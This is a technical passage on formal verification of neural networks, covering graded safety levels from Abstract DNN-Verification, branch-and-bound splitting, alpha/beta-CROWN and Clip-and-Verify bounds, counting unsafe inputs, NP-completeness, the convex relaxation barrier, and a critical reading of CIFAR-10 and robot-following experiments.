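When one safety level contains another, a result for one can settle the other. Suppose a level L lies inside a coarser level M. If all the network's answers lie in L, they also lie in M, so a proof of L is also a proof of M. If an input's answer lies outside M, it also lies outside L, so a counterexample to M is also a counterexample to L.

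A proof at one level also proves every coarser level, and a refutation also refutes every finer one. When the levels form a chain, a verifier may refute the finest, prove the coarsest and leave some in between undecided. If there are many levels, it can start in the middle and move to a finer level after a proof or a coarser one after a refutation. If the middle level is undecided, it has to check both finer and coarser levels.

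A counterexample that the network assigns to class k refutes exactly those levels that do not contain k. For a photograph of a cat with the chain {cat} ⊂ Mammals ⊂ Animals, an altered image classified as a dog refutes only {cat}, one classified as a frog refutes {cat} and Mammals, and one classified as a truck refutes all three. A verifier that stops at the first failure of {cat} and records only "not robust" discards this information.

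If neither of two levels contains the other, proving or refuting one doesn't necessarily decide the other. But proving both can establish a stricter level. If a verifier proves both Mammals and Terrain Vehicles for a photograph of a horse, the network's answer must lie in both groups. The only class in both is "horse", so the verifier has proven the strictest level. Refuting both levels, however, does not refute their union. If the network reads one altered image as a truck and another as a cat, the first refutes Mammals and the second refutes Terrain Vehicles, but each of the network's answers might still lie in at least one of the two groups.

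### Proposition 2 and the meaning of "abstract safe"

Marzari and colleagues state one case of this transfer as Proposition 2. If a network is safe with respect to a set S, it is also abstract safe with respect to any hierarchy that has S among its levels. The proof is that if the answer set A lies inside S, then monotonicity gives ρ(A) ⊆ ρ(S) = S, and S is smaller than the set of all answers.

The proposition requires S to be a level because rounding up could otherwise lose the guarantee. Suppose S is {c₂, c₃, c₅} and the only levels are {c₁, c₂} and the set of all answers. The answer set {c₂, c₅} lies inside S, but it rounds up to the set of all answers. The condition is stricter than necessary, because S only needs to lie inside some level smaller than the set of all answers. For example, {cat} is not a level of the hierarchy C₂, but a proof that the network always answers "cat" still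 proves Mammals.

Under Proposition 2, every safe network is also abstract safe. In their experiments, Marzari and colleagues count the two separately and use "abstract safe" to mean that the verifier proved a tolerated level but not the strictest one. Their counts of abstract safe cases therefore exclude the safe ones, which would also count as abstract safe under Proposition 2.

Even in the narrower sense, the label does not show that the network ever makes a mistake. Marzari and colleagues describe abstract safety as output that differs from the exact target class but stays within a tolerated region. Their formal definition is weaker because it only limits which answers the network can give, without requiring any to fall outside the strictest level.

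The five-output network shows both possibilities. With x₁ raised to 1.8, the verdict from interval arithmetic is abstract safe, even though the network never chooses c₁ and all its answers are in the strictest level. With x₃ lowered to 0, the verdict is the same, but the network chooses c₁ at (0, 0, 0). An engineer could use tighter bounds in the first case, but the second calls for retraining the network or arranging a fallback for c₁.

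A verifier can distinguish these cases by reporting the finest level it has proven and any counterexamples to finer levels. For the four-output network, the report would be "{c₁, c₃} proven, {c₁} refuted at (1, 0)". For the five-output network with x₁ raised and only interval bounds, it would be "{c₁, c₂, c₃, c₅} proven, {c₂, c₃, c₅} undecided".

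## Splitting an inconclusive problem, and why the cost grows

A verifier that cannot decide a level over the whole input region can split the problem into smaller parts and bound each one separately, a procedure called branch and bound. Bounds are usually tighter on a part than on the whole. If every part satisfies the level, so does the region, and a counterexample in any part shows that the region does not. The verifier keeps splitting the undecided parts until it has settled all of them or runs out of time. The weakness of this procedure is that the number of parts can double with every round of splitting.

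### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

A verifier can cut the box of inputs in two, for example at x₁ = 0.5. Or it can pick an unstable neuron with input z and treat the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, since the ReLU is linear in each.

The four-output network shows the difference. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its second score is y₂ = x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This score is never negative, but linear bounds guarantee only that it is at least −0.5. Suppose the property is that y₂ stays above −0.1.

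A single split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ settles this, as it did for star sets. y₂ is 2x₂ on one part and x₁ + x₂ on the other, and neither can be negative.

Input splitting takes longer. Suppose the verifier cuts every undecided square into quarters. The hardest square to verify is always the one at the origin. If its side is s, linear bounds give y₂ ≥ −0.5s there, so the verifier can prove the property only when s is below 0.2. This takes three rounds of cutting and leaves ten squares. If the property were y₂ ≥ 0, the method would never finish, because −0.5s is negative for every s.

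Neuron splitting always finishes in principle, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and a linear program gives the exact answer on each. Input splitting is not guaranteed to finish when a property holds without any margin.

Input splitting tightens the bounds on every neuron in every layer, while a neuron split fixes only one neuron directly. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box gives 32 boxes for the aircraft controller, which has five inputs, and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of a handwritten digit. According to the developers' descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

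The order of the splits doesn't affect correctness, but it can greatly affect the number of parts. A common rule is to split the neuron with the loosest approximation first. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], the upper line lies furthest above the true graph at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 for an input in [−1, 1] but only about 0.01 for an input in [−0.01, 1], so a verifier would split the first neuron and might not split the second.

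### How α-CROWN and β-CROWN tighten the bounds

After a neuron split, each part comes with a condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂. A verifier that ignores the condition can get a worse bound than it had before splitting. In the four-output network, y₁ − y₂ = 1 + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and linear bounds on the whole square already give the exact minimum of 1. In the part where x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference becomes 1 + x₁ − x₂. A verifier that ignores the condition minimizes this over the whole square and gets 0, at the input (0, 1), which is outside this part.

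β-CROWN includes the condition by adding a multiple of it to the expression. Here the condition is x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0, and for any β ≥ 0 the verifier can minimise

1 + x₁ − x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁) = 1 + (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂)

over the whole square. Within the part, the added term is never positive, so it can only lower the expression, and the minimum is still a sound lower bound on y₁ − y₂. That minimum is 1 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 it is 0, and with β = 1 it is 1, the exact value.

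The verifier keeps the original box, where minimising a linear expression takes a single sum, and adds one multiplier for each split neuron, so it never has to describe the oddly shaped part itself.

For the neurons that are still unstable, α-CROWN adjusts the slope α of each lower line, and the best slope may lie between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) equals half the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it is never negative. Its linear lower bound is −|α − 0.5|, which is exact only for α = 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN and processes many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

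In practice, most of this optimisation happens at the output. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) explains that existing implementations compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start, and reuse them for every part. Hidden neurons can outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so optimising all their bounds again after each split would take too much computation. But the line for each unstable ReLU depends on those initial bounds, so the approximation stays looser than necessary in every part.

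### Clip-and-Verify

Zhou and colleagues tighten the hidden bounds with linear conditions that the verifier has already computed. Some come from neuron splits, and others come from the output bound, which may prove the property on some of the inputs even when it cannot prove the property on the whole region.

Suppose the task is to find where c₃ can beat c₁ in the four-output network. Linear bounds on the whole square gave y₁ − y₃ ≥ 2x₂ − 0.5. The right-hand side is negative for some inputs, so a standard verifier would report the square as undecided and split it. But the bound also proves that c₁ beats c₃ wherever x₂ is above 0.25, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the square and compute new bounds on the rest. Repeating this step gives the following boxes.

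| Round | Lower bound on y₁ − y₃ | Remaining x₁ | Remaining x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x₂ − 0.5 | [0, 1] | [0, 1/4] |
| 2 | −0.6x₁ + 2.6x₂ + 0.1 | [1/6, 1] | [0, 5/26] |
| 3 | −0.95x₁ + 2.95x₂ + 0.45 | [9/19, 1] | [0, 10/59] |
| 4 | −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5 | [1/2, 1] | [0, 1/6] |

By the fourth round the neuron is stable and the bound is exact. The remaining box is the smallest that contains every input for which c₃ wins, and the verifier found it without splitting.

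Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For one condition, a simple formula gives the new limits on all the inputs in time proportional to their number. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds to compute the bounds from scratch.

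Relaxed clipping always leaves a box, even when the condition cuts off a corner diagonally. Complete clipping applies the condition directly to each neuron's bound. In the last box above, x₁ − x₂ can be as low as 1/3, but among the inputs where c₃ wins or ties it is at least 1/2. To find such a bound, it adds β times the condition, as β-CROWN does, but computes the best β exactly. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope can change only where an input's coefficient changes sign. The algorithm sorts these points and picks the best. With several conditions, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

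Zhou and colleagues report the following subproblem counts and total times on three competition benchmarks. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, acasxu is the aircraft controller, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
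| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The headline 96% reduction in subproblems comes from lsnc, where running time fell by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, complete clipping produced the fewest subproblems but was slower than no clipping. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of running time when each one takes longer to solve. Clipping added only one proven property across these three benchmarks.

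Clipping mattered more on harder problems. Without it, α,β-CROWN failed to finish verifying a stability property of a simulated quadrotor in three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger input region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

### Measuring the unsafe part

A yes-or-no verifier can stop at its first counterexample, but an analyst may also want to know what fraction of inputs fail, or where they are. In the four-output network, the split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ showed that c₃ wins on a triangle covering 1/24 of the square, so the network meets the strict level {c₁} on 23/24 of its inputs and the tolerated level {c₁, c₃} on all of them.

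*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) named the general task of counting the inputs that violate a property or, when the inputs are real numbers, measuring the share of the region they occupy. Branch and bound can compute this share by splitting the region until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adding up the sizes of the unsafe parts. This usually takes much longer than finding one counterexample. If the parts are boxes, it may never finish, because a finite number of boxes cannot exactly fill a triangular region, for example. Stopping early still gives lower and upper limits on the unsafe share.

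Marzari and colleagues describe exact counting as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds, since a count of zero violations proves that it does. Marzari's thesis therefore covers approximate as well as exact counting, along with methods for enumerating safe regions, the parts of the input space where the property holds.

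The enumeration method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) relies on random samples, so its guarantees are probabilistic. For example, if 1,379 inputs drawn at random from a box are all safe, an analyst can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. The remaining 0.5% may still contain failures, so this does not prove that the whole box is safe.

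Counting can distinguish networks that receive the same verdict. When Marzari and colleagues lowered x₃ to 0 in their five-output network, the result was abstract safe because the network can choose c₁. The weights imply that c₁ scores higher than c₂ on only 0.11% of the widened region, so the network chooses c₁ on at most that share. By comparison, the 1/24 in the four-output network is about 4%. But these are shares of volume, and the probability of failure in use also depends on how often each input occurs.

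### When to stop splitting a graded problem

Marzari and colleagues suggest checking the levels in every part that branch and bound produces. A part that would need more splitting under the strictest level may already satisfy a coarser one, so the verifier can stop earlier.

Verifying the parts of a split region separately is sound only if all the parts satisfy the same level. Suppose a verifier splits the region around a CIFAR-10 photograph in two and obtains the answer set {cat, dog} for one part and {car, truck} for the other. In the hierarchy C₂, the first set fits inside Mammals and the second inside Terrain Vehicles. Each part passes on its own, but over the whole region the network may output cat or truck. The union {cat, dog, car, truck} fits only inside the set of all ten classes.

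Requiring each level to contain the correct answer doesn't always prevent this. For a photograph of a horse, one part might give {horse, truck} and the other {horse, cat}, and C₂ allows either set alone but not both together.

The analyst should therefore fix the target level L before splitting, and the verifier should close a part only when its answer set lies inside L. Alternatively, the verifier can collect the answer sets from all the parts and round up their union once at the end. The problem doesn't arise if the levels form a chain, because the coarsest level found across the parts then covers the whole region.

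The verifier also needs a correct rule for deciding when a property fails. Marzari and colleagues write that the search ends with a violation as soon as the output set of one part is not included in the safe set. This rule could refute a true property, because an enclosure that lies only partly outside the safe set is not a counterexample. The verifier should treat a part with such an enclosure as undecided.

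When L fails or remains undecided, the verifier can reuse its work for a coarser level M that contains L. Every part that satisfied L also satisfies M, so the verifier only has to check the other parts. With the same bounds and splits, a proof of M never needs more parts than a proof of L.

That supports the claim by Marzari and colleagues that the graded problem can need less computation than the usual one, but only for proofs. Refuting a strict level can take much less computation than proving a tolerated one. In the four-output network, a single run at (1, 0) refutes {c₁}, whereas proving {c₁, c₃} requires a bound over the whole square.

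### Why depth makes bounds worse

Slack in the bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even when the network does nothing complicated. Suppose each layer turns a pair of values by 45 degrees:

(a, b) → ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

The inputs start in the square where a and b both lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives both new values the range [−√2, √2]. The actual outputs form a tilted square within those ranges, but intervals cannot describe a tilted square, so the analysis continues with the larger upright square that encloses it. Each further layer multiplies the width by √2, so after 20 layers the intervals are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as at the start. The actual square has turned through 900 degrees and is back in its original position.

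ReLUs make the problem worse. Suppose each layer adds 2 to both values before a ReLU and the next layer subtracts it. The true values never go below −√2, so the ReLUs change nothing. From the third layer on, however, the intervals extend below −2, so the neurons look unstable and the verifier may split on them even though they are always active.

Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid this loss because they represent rotations exactly. They lose precision only at ReLUs that are unstable under the computed bounds. The next layer mixes the errors from these neurons. The wider ranges can make more neurons unstable in the following layer, which adds further error. Deep networks therefore tend to need more splits even when each layer is small.

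### How many cases there can be

Each unstable ReLU is either active or inactive, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, called activation patterns. With 50 unstable neurons, the maximum is about 10¹⁵. Zhou and colleagues point out that stabilising even a few neurons reduces this worst case considerably, since each one halves it.

But many patterns may be impossible. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and the patterns that can occur correspond to the regions between these boundaries. In the plane, for example, three lines create at most seven regions, although three neurons have eight patterns. In general, n boundaries in a space with d inputs create at most

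C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n boundaries. The formula follows from adding the boundaries one at a time. A new boundary creates one extra region for each piece into which the old boundaries divide it, and the boundary itself has only d − 1 dimensions.

For a layer of 50 neurons and 5 inputs, the sum is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

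With 784 inputs, the formula allows all 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵, because 50 boundaries can cross independently in so many dimensions. A computer can go through 2.4 million cases, but not 10¹⁵. This is one reason exact methods work much better for controllers with a few sensor readings than for images.

Depth weakens the advantage because, within each region of the first layer, the second layer's neurons are again linear functions of the 5 inputs and can divide that region into up to 2,369,936 pieces. Six such layers allow at most about 10³⁸ regions, which is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns of 300 neurons but still too many to enumerate. A trained network may have many fewer regions in the box of interest, and a verifier needs to visit only those that its bounds leave undecided.

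### Why no fast exact method is likely

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves one quickly in every case.

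The proof turns 3-SAT problems into networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A simplified construction uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

- For the clause "a or b or not c", let s = a + b + (1 − c). Then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
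- For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The network outputs the sum of the clause expressions minus the sum of the variable expressions. With m clauses, the output is at most m, and it reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output always stays below m" therefore fails exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This construction needs only one hidden layer, but the number of inputs has to grow with the number of variables.

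The problem is also in NP, because an activation pattern can serve as the proposed solution. Given the pattern, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly check whether an input with that pattern violates the property.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Whether the property holds is the opposite question, which belongs to the class coNP. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) accordingly cites the result by Katz and colleagues as showing that computing exact robustness is coNP-hard.

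### Is Abstract DNN-Verification NP-complete?

Marzari and colleagues state in their Proposition 3 that Abstract DNN-Verification is NP-complete. This is very unlikely to be true of the problem as they define it. Their definition includes the abstract analysis in the input, and the verdict depends only on the answer set that the analysis computes. With intervals or zonotopes, a verifier can compute this set and compare it with a list of levels in polynomial time, so the problem could be NP-complete only if P = NP.

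Their own argument for membership in NP contains this calculation. They propose the set of computed outputs as the certificate, then explain how to compute it from the network in polynomial time. Because the verifier can compute this certificate quickly for itself, the problem needs no search.

For hardness, they cite the 3-SAT reduction by Katz and colleagues, which needs a verifier that distinguishes formulas with a solution from those without one. Interval arithmetic on the network above always gives an upper bound of at least m, whether or not the formula has a solution, so the verdict is "undecided" in both cases.

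The proposition is nearly correct for the exact question of whether some tolerated level contains every output the network actually gives. With only one tolerated level, this is the ordinary verification problem, so the general question is at least as hard. If the tolerated levels are given as a list, one counterexample for each is enough to show that the network fails. The exact question is therefore coNP-complete, and its complement is NP-complete.

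Marzari and colleagues probably mean this, since they attribute the difficulty to the number of refinements, which can grow exponentially. But their definition does not include refinement. The exponential growth occurs only when the verifier has to split, and a coarser level helps when it makes splitting unnecessary.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better approximations can also reduce the number of splits, but methods that describe each ReLU separately can do no better than the triangle around its graph. Even the triangle leaves gaps in most networks. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

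Multi-neuron relaxations describe several quantities together. In the four-output network, the triangle for h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) puts the minimum of y₂ at −0.5. A joint description of h₂ and the inputs to both hidden neurons adds the condition h₂ ≤ x₁, which holds because x₂ is never negative. Then y₂ = x₁ + x₂ − h₂ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so the added condition removes the need for a split. Mao and colleagues give a similar example with the larger of two inputs, computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, and a joint description gives the true maximum of 1.

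They then prove that no amount of joint description within single layers is enough for every network. Their example has inputs between −1 and 1 and begins with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with two thin arms, one reaching (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). The next layer computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains the ends of both arms also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. A method that passes a convex set from one layer to the next must therefore report a minimum of 0 or less. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

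Relaxations that describe several layers together can remove the error here, but Mao and colleagues show that such relaxations fail on other networks unless they cover every layer. For example, a method that covers at most 90% of the layers at once fails when the two halves of the network are separated by enough layers that only copy their inputs. No single description then spans both the part that creates the arms and the part that measures the distance. The same holds for any fixed fraction below 100%, and similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

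Splitting overcomes the barrier. In the example, three parts are enough: one where u₂ is inactive, one where u₂ is active and u₁ is inactive, and one where both are active. In each part, the pairs (u₁, u₂) form a convex set, so the best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact, even though neurons in the next layer may still be unstable. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with this relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than branch and bound with a single-neuron method, and that it needs exponentially fewer in one family of networks.

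The comparison counts parts rather than running time, and finding the best multi-neuron relaxation itself requires a great deal of computation. It also assumes that the single-neuron method continues until every neuron is stable, but a practical verifier stops as soon as its bounds prove the property. Mao and colleagues suggest using multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. MN-BaB, a verifier from 2022, already does this, although they say that all existing methods use single-neuron relaxations.

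Zhou and colleagues tested their clipping method with β-CROWN and then with BICCOS, which adds linear conditions linking several neurons. The extra conditions raised the number of proven properties from 126 to 131 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 140 to 144 on a TinyImageNet benchmark. The average time per proven property also rose, from 6.6 to 8.2 seconds on CIFAR-100 and from 9.5 to 10.5 seconds on TinyImageNet.

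## What graded verification has shown in experiments

Marzari and colleagues tested graded verification on an image classifier and a simulated robot. The experiments were small, with 50 classifier instances at each of two radii and nine verdicts for the robot, but they show what the extra levels add to a yes-or-no answer. They also show where the comparison with ordinary verification is less favourable than it looks.

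### Groups of classes on CIFAR-10

For the classifier, Marzari and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN up to 100 seconds on each CIFAR-10 instance. They used input regions of radius 1/255 and 2/255, which allow each colour value to change by at most one or two of its 256 levels. They tested the three hierarchies described earlier. C₁ keeps the ten classes apart, C₂ uses categories such as Mammals and Terrain Vehicles, and C₃ only separates animals from vehicles.

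| ε | Hierarchy | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | C₁ | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | C₂ | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | C₃ | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | C₁ | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | C₂ | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | C₃ | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

"Safe" means the verifier proved the exact class, so the "Safe" column stays the same at each radius. The other columns show what happened to the remaining instances.

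The results at 1/255 are easy to interpret because nothing timed out. Four images have a perturbed version that the network gets wrong. For two of them, the wrong answers stay within a category of C₂, and for all four, the network never confuses an animal with a vehicle. An ordinary verifier would have reported the four failures but not their severity.

At 2/255, the 18 instances that are abstract safe under C₃ include some that had failed under C₁ and some that had timed out. Only 11 had failed, so at least 7 of the 18 had timed out, and for those nobody knows whether the network ever leaves the exact class. At least 6 of the 18 had failed, since there were only 12 timeouts. On these the network does make mistakes, but they stay within the group. The published counts don't allow a finer breakdown.

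Marzari and colleagues conclude that the network reliably distinguishes animals from vehicles at 1/255. It did so in all 50 instances, but if these are a random sample, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

### How much of the gain is automatic

A proof of "cat" is also a proof of "animal", so adding coarser levels cannot reduce the number of instances proven at some level. The informative result at 2/255 is therefore the size of the increase, from 27 to 45 proven instances.

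In this experiment, timeouts fell from 12 to 4 when the specification required only the correct group rather than the exact class. They could have risen, because refuting the exact class can be quicker than proving the group. Still, the drop is not surprising, since a coarser level leaves fewer ways to fail.

It is also unclear how much the meaning of the groups matters. Large groups are easier to prove than small ones whatever they contain, and a control experiment with random groups of the same sizes would separate the effect of size from the effect of meaning. For an image of an animal, five of the nine wrong classes are also animals. If all four images that failed at 1/255 showed animals, and the network could confuse each with just one other class picked at random, all four confusions would stay within the group about one time in ten. So four out of four is only weak evidence that the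 network's mistakes follow the hierarchy.

Marzari and colleagues say their approach takes the same computational effort as ordinary verification in the worst case, and possibly less. This is right if the verifier computes one set of bounds and uses them to check every level, or if it tries only a coarse level. But the table distinguishes safe from abstract safe, which also requires an answer for the exact class. If each hierarchy gets a separate run, the timeouts alone take 1,200 seconds for C₁, 800 more for C₂ and 400 more for C₃. A fairer baseline would give the exact-class query the same total time and count how many of its 12 timeouts remain. The experiment reports verdicts rather than running times, so it doesn't show whether graded verification saves computation overall.

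### A robot that follows a person

The second experiment uses Habitat, a simulator for training and testing agents in 3D environments, to test the robot that has to follow a humanoid. The robot's publicly released controller combines ResNet18, an image-processing network, with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next. It receives images from a depth camera on the robot's arm and from stereo depth cameras, plus a yes-or-no signal from a human detector.

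Marzari and colleagues picked three dangerous situations from recorded trajectories and applied three perturbations:

- A light patch brightens a 16 × 16 area of the image. A pixel of brightness p becomes p + ε(1 − p), with ε = 1.
- An ε-ball of radius 0.08 lets every input feature vary independently.
- A sensor rupture turns each pixel in a 32 × 32 area black with probability 0.3.

| Situation | Light patch | ε-ball | Sensor rupture |
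|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The humanoid approaches | Abstract safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe |
| 2. The humanoid walks away | Safe | Abstract safe | Abstract safe |
| 3. The humanoid approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The preprint's table omits the last row, sensor rupture in situation 3, which Marzari includes in the thesis. According to the preprint's text, all the attacks in that situation resulted in safe behaviour.

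The main argument for grading comes from situation 1. An ordinary verifier would report a failure for all three perturbations, because the robot does not meet the strict thresholds under any of them. The relaxed level separates them. The robot still backs away at 0.4 or more under the light patch and the ε-ball, although it may turn, but it does not under the sensor rupture. An engineer would want to know this, since the robot can hit someone if it fails to back away.

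However, "unsafe" still covers a wide range here. A robot that backs away at 0.39 gets the same verdict as one that drives forward into the humanoid. With a continuous output, the verifier could report the computed range of v and ω, which contains more information than any level and lets each reader apply their own threshold. Levels are more useful for classifiers, whose possible answers have no natural scale.

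All three perturbations met the strict level, so the relaxed level for situation 3, which would have allowed the robot to reverse towards the humanoid behind it, was not needed.

### One rupture or all of them

A proof should cover every input in a region, but the sensor-rupture test probably does not. Marzari and colleagues describe choosing pixels at random and restricting them to the interval [0, 0]. If the other pixels keep their original values, the region is a single image, and running the network once on it gives the answer without verification.

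The patch has 1,024 pixels, which can form 2¹⁰²⁴ possible patterns, and on average about 307 of the pixels turn black. One sampled pattern can show that the robot is vulnerable, so the "unsafe" verdict in situation 1 would be a genuine counterexample. The "abstract safe" and "safe" verdicts in the same column would hold only for the pattern tested.

The verifier can cover every rupture of the patch by letting each pixel range from 0 to its original value. A proof over this box would be sound because the box contains every rupture pattern, but it would be harder to obtain because the box also contains partly dimmed images that no rupture would produce. Alternatively, an analyst could test many randomly drawn rupture patterns and accept a statistical guarantee, like the one for safe regions. Either result would apply only to that position of the patch and that moment in the trajectory.

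The description of the light patch is similarly ambiguous. With ε = 1, the formula turns every pixel in the patch white, which again gives one image. If the verifier instead lets each pixel take any value between its original value and white, the region has 256 dimensions.

This affects the ranking of the perturbations, which Marzari and colleagues present as a main use of the method. The ε-ball contains infinitely many images, and one bad image among them is enough to lower the verdict. A perturbation tested on a single image has far fewer chances to fail. In situation 2 the light patch comes out as safe and the ε-ball as abstract safe, but this may only reflect how much each test covered. (Marzari and colleagues also describe the ε-ball as simulating Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, nearly 5% of the pixels would fall outside a ball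 of radius 0.08.)

The experiment used the group's own verifier, which enumerates safe regions and gives probabilistic guarantees. The table of verdicts doesn't include a confidence level, so it seems safest to read the robot results as a demonstration of the graded safety levels rather than as proofs about the robot.

With a simulator, one could also check whether the levels track actual harm by running the robot under each perturbation and counting how often it collides in the cases labelled safe, abstract safe and unsafe. The experiment produced the verdicts but did not include this check.

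### Cost-sensitive robustness

Researchers had been grading robustness for several years before Abstract DNN-Verification. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) starts from a cost table of the kind described earlier. Its motivating example is malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as harmless does more damage than the reverse.

In the simplest version every cost is 0 or 1. An image of class k is certified if, for every class j with cost 1, a lower bound on yₖ − yⱼ over the whole input region is at least 0. The bound comes from a linear relaxation that puts the usual triangle around each unstable ReLU, so the guarantee is deterministic. (For CIFAR-10 they used a faster approximation with random projections.)

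The cost-sensitive test resembles proving a safety level that contains all the zero-cost answers, but it is stricter because the correct class itself must outscore every costly class. Suppose a perturbed photograph of a cat scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "truck" and 2 for "cat". The network classifies it as "dog", which the Mammals level allows, but the cost-sensitive test fails because "truck" outscores "cat". A verifier that checks the level directly can therefore prove safety in some cases where the cost-sensitive test fails.

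For general costs, Zhang and Evans add up cost(k, j) over all the classes j that the bound cannot rule out, then average the totals over the images. The sum can rank images differently from the worst case. An image with nine remaining classes of cost 1 has a total of 9, while an image with one remaining class of cost 8 has a total of 8. But a network gives only one answer per image, so an attacker can do a harm of at most 1 with the first image and 8 with the second. Safety levels defined by a maximum cost correctly rank the second image as less safe.

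Zhang and Evans also used the costs to train networks, whereas Marzari and colleagues only measured existing ones. The training objective adds a penalty for each image,

log(1 + Σⱼ cost(k, j) · e^(−Jⱼ)),

where Jⱼ is the lower bound on yₖ − yⱼ. The penalty nearly vanishes when all the costly classes are well below the correct one, and errors of cost 0 don't contribute to it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans report substantially fewer costly errors than with a method that treats all errors alike, at about the same accuracy. They admit that neither dataset has an obvious real cost table, so they had to invent the costs, much as Marzari and colleagues had to invent the CIFAR-10 hierarchies.

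### Top-k and affinity robustness

When an image has more than one right label, such as a satellite photograph containing both a highway and a pasture, it seems pointless to demand that the network always pick the same one. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, therefore allow the network to guarantee a set of labels.

Leino and Fredrikson first define top-k robustness, which requires the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same throughout the input region, though their order may change. This requirement is not weaker than ordinary robustness, which is the case k = 1. Suppose three classes score 5, 3 and 2.8, and the difference between any two scores can change by at most 1. The first class always scores highest, but the second and third can swap places, so the network is robust for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness,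 which requires the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same for at least one k up to a chosen limit K.

Affinity robustness also requires the stable top-k set to lie inside one of several sets of classes that the analyst lets the network confuse. These affinity sets play the same role as safety levels. CIFAR-100, for example, comes with 20 groups of five related classes that can serve as affinity sets.

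But a stable top-k set is a stronger requirement than an answer that stays in a tolerated group. The earlier network with scores x, 1 − x and 0.4 always answers c₁ or c₂ when x is between 0 and 1, so it meets the safety level {c₁, c₂}, but it fails affinity robustness. It isn't robust for k = 1 because the winner changes. It isn't robust for k = 2 either, because the top two classes are c₁ and c₃ at x = 1 and c₂ and c₃ at x = 0.

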